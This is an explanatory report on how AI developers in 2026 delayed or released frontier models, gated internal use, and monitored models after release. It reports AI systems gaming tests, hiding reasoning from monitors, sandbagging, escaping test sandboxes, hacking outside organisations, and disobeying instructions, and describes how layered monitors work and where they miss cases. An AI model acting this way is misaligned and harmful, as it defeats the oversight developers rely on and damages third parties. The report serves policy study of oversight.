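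Deducting points for checking had a much larger effect. In a smaller set of 50 scenarios, all four models checked the evidence every time when checking lost them no points and came with no obligations. When it lost them 60 points, they checked between 18% and 72% of the time, depending on the model. These were written scenarios with imaginary points, and the models may have recognised them as tests, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real company. A company that uses AI to help decide on releases could avoid the problem by making safety checks automatic.

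## Have developers held models back when their own evidence told against release?

Tests rarely settle whether a model is safe, so developers often have to decide whether to delay a release when the evidence is worrying but incomplete. People who trust developers with this decision can point to several models held back in 2026. Critics answer that most of the delays were short, that the companies set their own terms, and that some acted only after an embarrassing incident.

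A delay is good evidence of self-restraint only if the developer lost more by waiting than it saved. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that would cause $10 billion in damage, and the developer could fix it by waiting a month. Waiting would save society an expected $500 million, but it would save the developer only $50 million if the developer would bear a tenth of the loss. If the month costs the developer $20 million in lost sales, it would wait out of self-interest. If the month costs $100 million and the developer still waits, something else must be restraining it, such as its published rules, its reputation or its executives' consciences.

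### Claude Mythos Preview and the suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is probably the best example of a developer holding a model back to its own disadvantage. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

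Outsiders can't check that estimate, because they don't know when the model was ready or how far behind Anthropic's rivals were. But they could see that ordinary customers had no access to Mythos. A wait of this length can also do a lot of good. In the earlier example, owners who fixed 15% of their vulnerable systems each month would protect nearly half of them in four months.

Anthropic's written rules don't seem to have required this delay. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from its policy in February. The policy had previously listed them only as an ability under assessment. Delaying anyway reflects well on Anthropic's judgement, but outsiders have no written standard for deciding whether four months was long enough.

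The restriction wasn't airtight. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June to comply with the Commerce Department's export controls. It had launched the model on its own judgement and disputed the government's concern, so the suspension is evidence about government power but provides little evidence about whether developers restrain themselves.

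### GPT-6 Astra: a Critical rating and a release two days later

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

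By 1 September the evidence was stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test with 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

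In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer. On a well-defended operating system, it gave an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released it two days later.

The company argued that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on filters outside the model and on finding and stopping abusive accounts.

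OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing security weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI also warned customers that its monitoring might interrupt legitimate work. It accepted some commercial cost by making the product less useful.

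OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, but outsiders can't work out how late the launch was without knowing the original date. Even on 1 September, OpenAI wouldn't give Axios a release date. *Path to Astra* also doesn't name the people who judged the safeguards adequate, though OpenAI's rules leave that decision to its leadership.

One piece of OpenAI's evidence did count against release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

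This was a serious problem because OpenAI was relying on monitoring to catch misbehaviour. AInauten's *Researchers fear safety disaster ahead of OpenAI’s Astra release*, which summarises a report by The Information, says some researchers called Astra's hidden reasoning one of the worst developments yet for AI safety.

OpenAI replied that most of these findings came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Both points are reasonable, but the better behaviour is harder to verify in a model that can hide its reasoning. OpenAI's rules didn't specify how much loss of monitoring would stop a launch, so leadership could weigh the loss against the improvements and go ahead.

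### GPT-6.1 Astra and the new safety cases

On 28 September, however, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests had shown that the model fell short of its safety standards, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour.

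This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer cancelling a release because of its own test results. But OpenAI probably gave up less than Anthropic did by holding back Mythos, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell and released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. An outsider would need both models' results on the same tests to judge whether GPT-6.2 had fixed the problem.

Since September, OpenAI has also been introducing safety cases for major training runs, and in November it acknowledged that its more careful approach slows releases. A safety case requires the team that wants to continue to argue that continuing is safe, and a reviewer can reject a weak argument without proving that the model would cause harm. Without a safety case, a worried researcher may have to show that a model is dangerous before anyone will stop work on it.

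OpenAI still writes its own safety cases and decides whether they are good enough. Because safety cases are still a goal, some training runs may go ahead with incomplete ones. Outside reviewers noticed gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini, and OpenAI's staff could miss similar gaps in their own, especially close to a launch.

### Meta's delay and Google's releases

Meta says it has also held back a model over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay of a Muse model while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The claim is difficult to assess without the planned launch date and the test results behind the decision. Zuckerberg also had a reason to emphasise the delay, since it supported his case that companies can restrain themselves.

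Google kept releasing models while Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some of theirs. It released four frontier models in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build its own successors.

These releases don't show that Google ignored bad evidence. Its tests may have been reassuring, or its safeguards may have been good enough. But Google has been slow to disclose at least one serious problem. KTVU reported that Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anyone judging Google's summer releases from public information would not have known about the break-ins.

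### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced two delays besides the postponed training run. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, Anthropic had put off the full internal deployment of a frontier model. It had also withheld some models from the general public until it could detect and prevent misuse more reliably.

Reports differ on which models the last measure covers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the pause covers only some of them. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement, so customers could still buy recent models.

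Amodei said no security incident had prompted the training delay, but Anthropic did have evidence against release when it paused that. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported that the company's safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough. At least for the models it has held back, Anthropic is doing what supporters of self-government would want.

Anthropic says it is using the extra time for substantial safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

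However, Anthropic has published no criteria for ending the training delay or the release pause. It will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and will resume general releases when its misuse detection meets a higher, unspecified standard. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic alone decides when its work is finished. An outsider could check a more definite promise, such as one to wait until an independent evaluator finds that a filter blocks 99% of test attacks. METR's staff, who now work inside Anthropic, could in principle confirm when training starts, but they would have no definite standard to compare the safeguards with.

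Anthropic had also told investors about the training delay before the announcement. In its share prospectus of 26 October, it presented the delay as a business risk and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. It publicised the delay as a safety measure only after listing its shares.

### What the delays cost

Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to keep releasing models. It raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day before falling to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. UNN reports that the shares had fallen below their offering price in the week before Amodei's announcement. UNN also says investor pressure is part of the reason Anthropic waits only 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says Anthropic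 may extend it.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reported. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from Amodei's essay. But the rise makes it harder to argue that the delay was a large sacrifice for shareholders.

Restraint can have commercial benefits too. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. A delay might do both, losing sales this year and attracting better staff next year. An outsider would need Anthropic's internal forecasts for both outcomes to estimate the net cost.

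| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | What they restricted | How long | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | General access | February to June, by Amodei's account | That the public had no access, but not when the model was ready |
| Claude Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | Foreign access, which led Anthropic to cut off everyone | 12 June to 1 July | The loss of access and its return |
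| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Some internal work, then advanced hacking functions | Several weeks before launch, with no end date for the remaining limits | Published test results, but not the original launch date |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The whole release | Permanently, though a successor followed within two months | That the model never came out |
| A Muse model | Meta | Its launch | Unclear | Very little |
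| New frontier models | Anthropic | General release of some models and full internal use of one | No end date | Which models are on sale, but not the standard for resuming |
| Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks | The prospectus, but not the original schedule |

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made a firmer promise in its first safety policy, in 2023. It wrote, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund explain that the promise covered deployment as well as development. Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026.

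The pledge had always included an exception. At first, Anthropic could relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

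Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was that its rivals would carry on. It repeated this argument in June, saying a pause by one company would change who leads the field without giving society a proper chance to decide what to do. Quartz (2026) reported that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Verification would be difficult because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo.

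Anthropic also thought the old rules encouraged bad assessments. Its staff would have a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold if doing so would force the company to pause or buy very expensive safeguards. The danger is real, but OpenAI classified Astra as Critical even though the rating required stronger safeguards during development.

Critics answer that the pledge made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to release a dangerous model. Journalists and regulators would probably have noticed a broken promise to pause. Under the new policy, the company can publish a finding that the risk is too high, explain why it is going ahead anyway, and attract less attention. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without copying Anthropic's new risk reports. They argue that if competition really is the problem, Anthropic should push harder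 for regulation. Anthropic has since done so, most clearly in Amodei's November proposals.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have given the company a reason to play down the danger of its models. They prefer that it openly admit what it won't do.

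Anthropic's argument about rivals is a stronger case for continuing to train models than for releasing them. A developer that stops training may fall behind, but one that only withholds a model from the public can still use it for safety research and for building the next model. Withholding a model does lose revenue that could pay for future training, but Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for months while its rivals carried on. It could have dropped its promise to stop developing models with inadequate safeguards and still promised not to release them.

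Anthropic had dropped a smaller promise earlier. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth safety level by the time it had a model that needed the third. Claude Opus 4 reached the third level in May 2025, but Anthropic hadn't completed the definition, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that it had changed the system in October 2024 and that its current policy did include ability thresholds for the fourth level. The policy did not include the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic published the revision but discussed this change only in a marked-up copy of the policy.

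### What the public record leaves out

Many of the companies' precautions followed incidents that were already public or soon would be. OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's training pause followed two incidents disclosed in late July. A company that acts after such an incident may be learning from it, but it also has a reason to repair its reputation. The restrictions on Mythos and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 are better evidence of self-restraint because the developers were responding to what they had learned about the models themselves.

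Neither company has stopped developing frontier models (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test for deciding this. The companies also set their own standards for their smaller delays. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September, argues that people should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). By that standard, never selling a model counts for more than delaying training past a date that only the company knew.

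The public record may also be biased, because a company has more reason to announce that it held a model back than that it released one against its staff's advice. Suppose one developer has worrying evidence about ten models, announces that it is holding back three, and quietly releases the other seven. Another developer has worrying evidence about three models and announces that it is holding back all of them. The public sees three announcements from each company and can't tell that the first released most of the models it had worrying evidence about.

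Outsiders can't correct for this bias by asking OpenAI's board how often it has intervened. OpenAI gave the board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

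## Does the decision come too late if it is taken at public release?

When a developer holds a model back from customers, its staff can still use it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Most of the rules described so far apply in full only when a model is about to go on sale.

Release could reasonably remain the main decision, because it takes a model from a few thousand employees to millions of strangers, some of them criminals, and because a developer can't learn much about a model without using it. People who want an earlier decision reply that employees often work with a more powerful model with fewer safeguards and more access. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI's staff can give an internally deployed model access to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure.

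Models inside a company also increasingly help build their successors. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, warns that a company might unknowingly use a scheming model to automate AI research, or even to replace its safety researchers. Such a model could distort experiments in ways staff would struggle to notice. Testing its successor before release might not reveal the damage, especially if the scheming model had helped write the tests.

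Outsiders don't always finish testing a model before its developer deploys it internally. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer said outsiders had tested for scheming and hacking ability before broad internal deployment, while another said outsiders had finished their safety tests only afterwards.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began while OpenAI was testing the models, a stage even earlier than internal deployment. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can attack flawed software. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company never intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was launching that month, also took part. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had removed the safeguards that customers' versions have, and it relied on an isolated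 environment to contain the models.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. When agents couldn't solve their task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

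OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission during training | Training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | A second alert led staff to a serious break-in on an internal service | Took the service offline and added protections |
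| 7 July | | Resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19 July | A new alert revealed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Began to investigate and stopped the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and began containment |
| 25 July | | Stopped all training and use of the research model |

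These tests don't appear to have needed the kind of approval a release needs. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, only a Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development, and OpenAI did not determine that Astra might be Critical until 7 August, after the attack. The most important decisions were therefore operational, such as the advice on 27 June to let the run continue and the restart on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

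Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests, according to a New York Times investigation carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said executives told them that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI replied that it takes security concerns seriously. If the employees' account is right, the pressure to release on schedule made testing less safe, even though no release decision covered that stage.

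METR's investigation cannot show how much difference better supervision would have made, because it did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response. The record of missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

Other developers have had similar failures during tests. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta's Muse model attacked another company after a configuration mistake during outside testing gave it internet access.

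### A withdrawn internal model and an 11-day halt

Another OpenAI incident did involve internal deployment. A model that employees were using posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model and improved its safeguards. Before returning it to internal use, OpenAI checked a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of the model's earlier internal sessions.

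OpenAI had no legal duty to withdraw the model, and doing so slowed its research. The withdrawal is therefore fairly good evidence that a developer can reverse an internal deployment when it wants to. But Transformer notes that OpenAI did not disclose the incident until at least ten weeks after it happened. During that time, OpenAI publicly celebrated the same model's mathematical results without mentioning its misbehaviour.

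The next serious incident occurred in training on 20 September, when a network configuration error gave a research model limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitors caught it within minutes, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome. OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume. The halt probably disrupted OpenAI's work more than withdrawing a single model would have, since it affected several.

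### What a test of the finished model can miss

Apollo Research objects to relying on tests of a finished model. Internal use may have caused harm before those tests begin, a deceptive model may recognise that it is being tested, and the tests may not show how the model came to behave as it does. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to assess training runs, which is part of its pilot at OpenAI.

The Hugging Face investigation supports paying attention to training. OpenAI searched millions of records from past training and tests, and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one task, an agent copied a hidden answer into its submission and received a reward, so the training reinforced the cheating. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply during one run. A reviewer who examined those records in the spring might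 have raised an alarm in time, though OpenAI chose what to search for with hindsight.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. The investigators would look beyond the model and ask how training and the conditions of use led to the misbehaviour. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

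The conditions of use can matter as much as the model. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task. In early experiments, running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and software reduced this tendency more than a hundredfold compared with the bare test set-up. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and tested only one kind of misbehaviour. Still, a model could pass a release review with ChatGPT's protections in place and remain dangerous in a research cluster without them, so an evaluator would need to examine the company's procedures for each setting.

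### Controls before release

OpenAI conducts safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal deployment and again before release, and it relies on different protections at each stage. During research, when the company knows least about a model's alignment, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research system. Once employees start using a model, the company has to loosen that isolation, so alignment and limits on the model's actions matter more.

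A developer has to allow tests on a model before it can see the results, so it first has to decide whether the test environment would contain the model if it were as dangerous as anyone fears. OpenAI judged this incorrectly in July.

Two of Anthropic's measures also take effect before release. The company delayed one model's full internal deployment, and for 14 days it keeps a new model from working on capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He describes such rules as "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which each model builds a better one with little human involvement.

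A wait of 60 days would usually delay the next model by less than 60 days, because researchers could carry on with the old model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of D days costs

D × (1 − 1/s)

days of progress. With s = 1.5, a 60-day wait costs 20 days. With s = 3, it costs 40. The rule would therefore slow a developer most after the largest advances, when people have had the least experience with anything similar.

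US state laws require much less. California's SB 53 requires a developer to review whether its safeguards are adequate when it decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally", as quoted by Transformer. It isn't clear that a test such as ExploitGym counts as extensive use. The largest developers must also report regularly to the state on the risks of internal use, normally every three months. Those reports are private, a single adviser reviews them, and the state can't make a company act on them. New York's law has nearly identical wording on internal use. Transformer adds that OpenAI may not have been required to report the July attack under any of the state laws.

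The EU's code of practice is stricter, because its rule on acceptable risk covers development and use as well as release. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the Act may not cover a prototype that its developer never plans to sell.

| Control | What it restricts | Who lets the model proceed |
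|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety reviews | The move from research to internal use, and then to release | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay | Full internal use of one frontier model | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A new model's work on capabilities research | Anthropic |
| Proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Use of a much more capable model to improve the next generation | The developer, unless an agency extends the wait |
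| SB 53 | Nothing directly, though the developer must review its safeguards | The developer |
| EU code of practice | Development or use when the risk is unacceptable | The developer, subject to the Commission's checks |

### Objections to an earlier decision

Controls on internal use can slow safety research. OpenAI's tighter rules caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A researcher who studies how a model deceives people needs access to that model, and testing an older one may not help. OpenAI reduced the problem by moving safety and alignment work to secure environments first. A waiting period could similarly exempt safety research. Anthropic's does so in principle, because it restricts only capabilities research.

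But the exemption depends on telling the two kinds of research apart. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained them to remember better. This made them more likely to respect a user's limits, and probably also better at long tasks, including AI research. A company under competitive pressure could label much of its ordinary development as safety work. An outside reviewer could examine doubtful projects, or the rule could restrict what the new model does, for example by barring it from writing code for the next training run, whatever the purpose.

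Earlier review would also expose more trade secrets, because someone who reviews a training run may learn how to build the model, while a tester of the finished product learns what it can do. OpenAI limited METR to publishing 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and withheld some figures to protect its intellectual property. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to restrict what reviewers publish, but a weak one for keeping them out, because Anthropic already gives METR's staff access close to that of its own risk teams.

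Fourteen days may be too short to find much. In OpenAI's account, an agent first tried to get around the research environment's controls on 8 May, 64 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. A 14-day wait starting that day would have ended on 22 May, before staff noticed the agents' messages. METR needed about 11 weeks to assess Anthropic's faster development, which would fit in a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. But a longer wait isn't useful by itself. OpenAI had several weeks of warnings before July and let the tests continue.

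### How to tell whether an earlier gate works

Replaying old incidents is an easy first check of new monitors. When OpenAI ran its new monitors on July's records, they raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the people who built the monitors already knew what had gone wrong in July. September's incident is better evidence because it was new, though the monitors caught the model only after it had got past the network's barriers.

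Outsiders could test a safety review by occasionally giving the reviewers a file on a model with known, serious misbehaviour in its records, without telling them it was a trial. If the reviewers approved the model, the company would know that its review was weak. Without such trials, an unbroken run of approvals might mean either that every model was safe or that nobody read the files carefully.

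For a waiting period, the most useful evidence would be the dates on which serious faults came to light. Suppose each hidden fault has a 3% chance of surfacing on any given day of testing. The chance of finding it within D days is

1 − 0.97ᴰ,

which is 35% after 14 days, 84% after 60 and 94% after 90. On these figures, 14 days would miss most faults, while the last 30 days of a 90-day wait would add little. If the daily chance were 10%, 14 days would be enough to find 77% of them. Developers could work out the real rate from their own incident logs, and an agency could use it to set the length of a legal wait.

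Someone would also have to confirm that the developer waited before using a new model for capabilities research. Access records would show when that use began, and METR's staff at Anthropic are well placed to ask for them.

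## What monitoring after release can and cannot detect

A longer wait before release gives a developer's staff more time to find faults, but customers will still find others. They use a model in ways no employee thought of, and a few of them set out to misuse it. A developer that hosts its model can then restrict it or roll it back, provided it notices the problem. Seven kinds of evidence can help:

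| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitors of conversations and of AI agents' actions | Known kinds of misuse and misbehaviour, within minutes and across huge numbers of sessions | New kinds of harm, and people or models that disguise what they are doing |
| Human review of a sample | Problems that nobody has built a monitor for | Rare events, because people can read only a tiny share of sessions |
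| Privacy-preserving analysis of usage | Patterns across many sessions | The details that separate a crime from honest work |
| Account investigations | What one person or group did over several weeks | Anyone who never aroused suspicion, and anything done with another company's model |
| User complaints | Common faults that annoy people | Faults that please the user, and harm to people who don't use the model |
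| Outside researchers' reports | Security flaws and weak safeguards | Anything that appears only in private logs |
| Deployers' logs | What happened after the model answered | Other customers' use |

Outside researchers can find faults in a product that has already passed its developer's tests. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, in July 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, then attacked it. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and at first thought nobody could exploit them. It then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. CAISI had received early access to the product, so researchers without that help might have found less.

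Deployers often learn what happened after a model's output was used. The bank in the earlier example would learn that an applicant its model had recommended stopped repaying the loan, but the developer would see only a plausible recommendation unless the bank shared what it knew.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses nearly all of this evidence. Other people run the model, so the developer has no conversations to scan and no accounts to investigate or close. It can still read complaints and outside research, and some deployers may send it their logs. A cloud company that hosts an open model can monitor its own customers, but a criminal can avoid this monitoring by running a private copy.

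### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Monitoring after release works best when a fault is common and easy to see. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people and agreed with them even when they had bad ideas or were angry or upset.

OpenAI said afterwards that its tests before release had generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update.

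The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising plainly bad ideas. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users.

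User ratings had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people often like a flattering answer when they receive it. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an angry opinion post, blames this signal and argues that the model kept contributing to delusions and suicides even after the rollback. Whether or not that is right, complaints are a poor way to detect this kind of harm, because a user whose delusion the model encourages may be happy with its answers.

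In January 2026, OpenAI described using a reasoning model to read conversations and look for subtle signs that the user wasn't helped, even when the user hadn't complained or noticed a problem. This could reveal faults that nobody had anticipated. It would work less well when the user is satisfied, for example when a criminal gets the answer he wanted.

### Privacy and misuse across many conversations

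The most serious misuse may be hard to recognise in any one conversation. An attacker can test a model's safeguards over many sessions, or divide a project among several accounts. A developer can notice this only by comparing sessions, which is difficult if it has promised not to keep them.

OpenAI makes that promise to some business customers, under an arrangement called zero data retention. Its safeguards for these customers checked each request separately, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across related sessions. The content stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer holds. If the system finds a likely problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity but can't read the conversations.

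Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, as Mynavi News' *OpenAI、ゼロデータ保持を維持する新安全技術 30日保持のAnthropicと異なるアプローチ* (2026) reports. OpenAI can also keep customers' content for up to 30 days to look for abuse, unless they have zero data retention, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI busca detectar riesgos entre sesiones sin exponer el contenido empresarial* (2026). If an attacker worked for three months before anyone became suspicious, 30 days of retention would leave an investigator with only the last month of conversations.

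Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI keeps only the alert and leaves the investigation to the customer. OpenAI's approach suits an honest bank with one dishonest employee, because the bank will want to investigate. If the customer itself is the criminal, OpenAI has to decide, without seeing the evidence, whether to close the account. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details of how it would handle false alarms.

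### OpenAI's four layers

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described a separate system, which mainly looks for misbehaviour by the models themselves, such as deceiving people or exceeding their authority. It starts with cheap checks and uses more computing power on suspicious cases. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes four layers:

1. **Probes.** Small programs look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to raise too many alarms rather than too few, and also passes on a random 5% of the activity they clear.
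2. **An AI reviewer.** Another model reads the agent's recent conversation, its reasoning and its use of tools.
3. **An investigating agent.** If the reviewer is suspicious, this agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the full history and run code in an isolated environment.
4. **A wider investigation.** For sensitive work such as training, software compares the agent's records with network logs and past incidents, then decides whether to alert a person.

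Anthropic and Google DeepMind run probes that need little compute before checks that need more, according to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026).

The random 5% sample can reveal what the probes miss. Suppose the probes miss a new kind of misbehaviour every time, but the AI reviewer would recognise it. If the misbehaviour happens 100 times, there is a 99% chance that the reviewer sees at least one case, but if it happens only once, the chance is 5%. The sample will therefore probably expose a recurring weakness, but it offers little protection against a single disastrous act.

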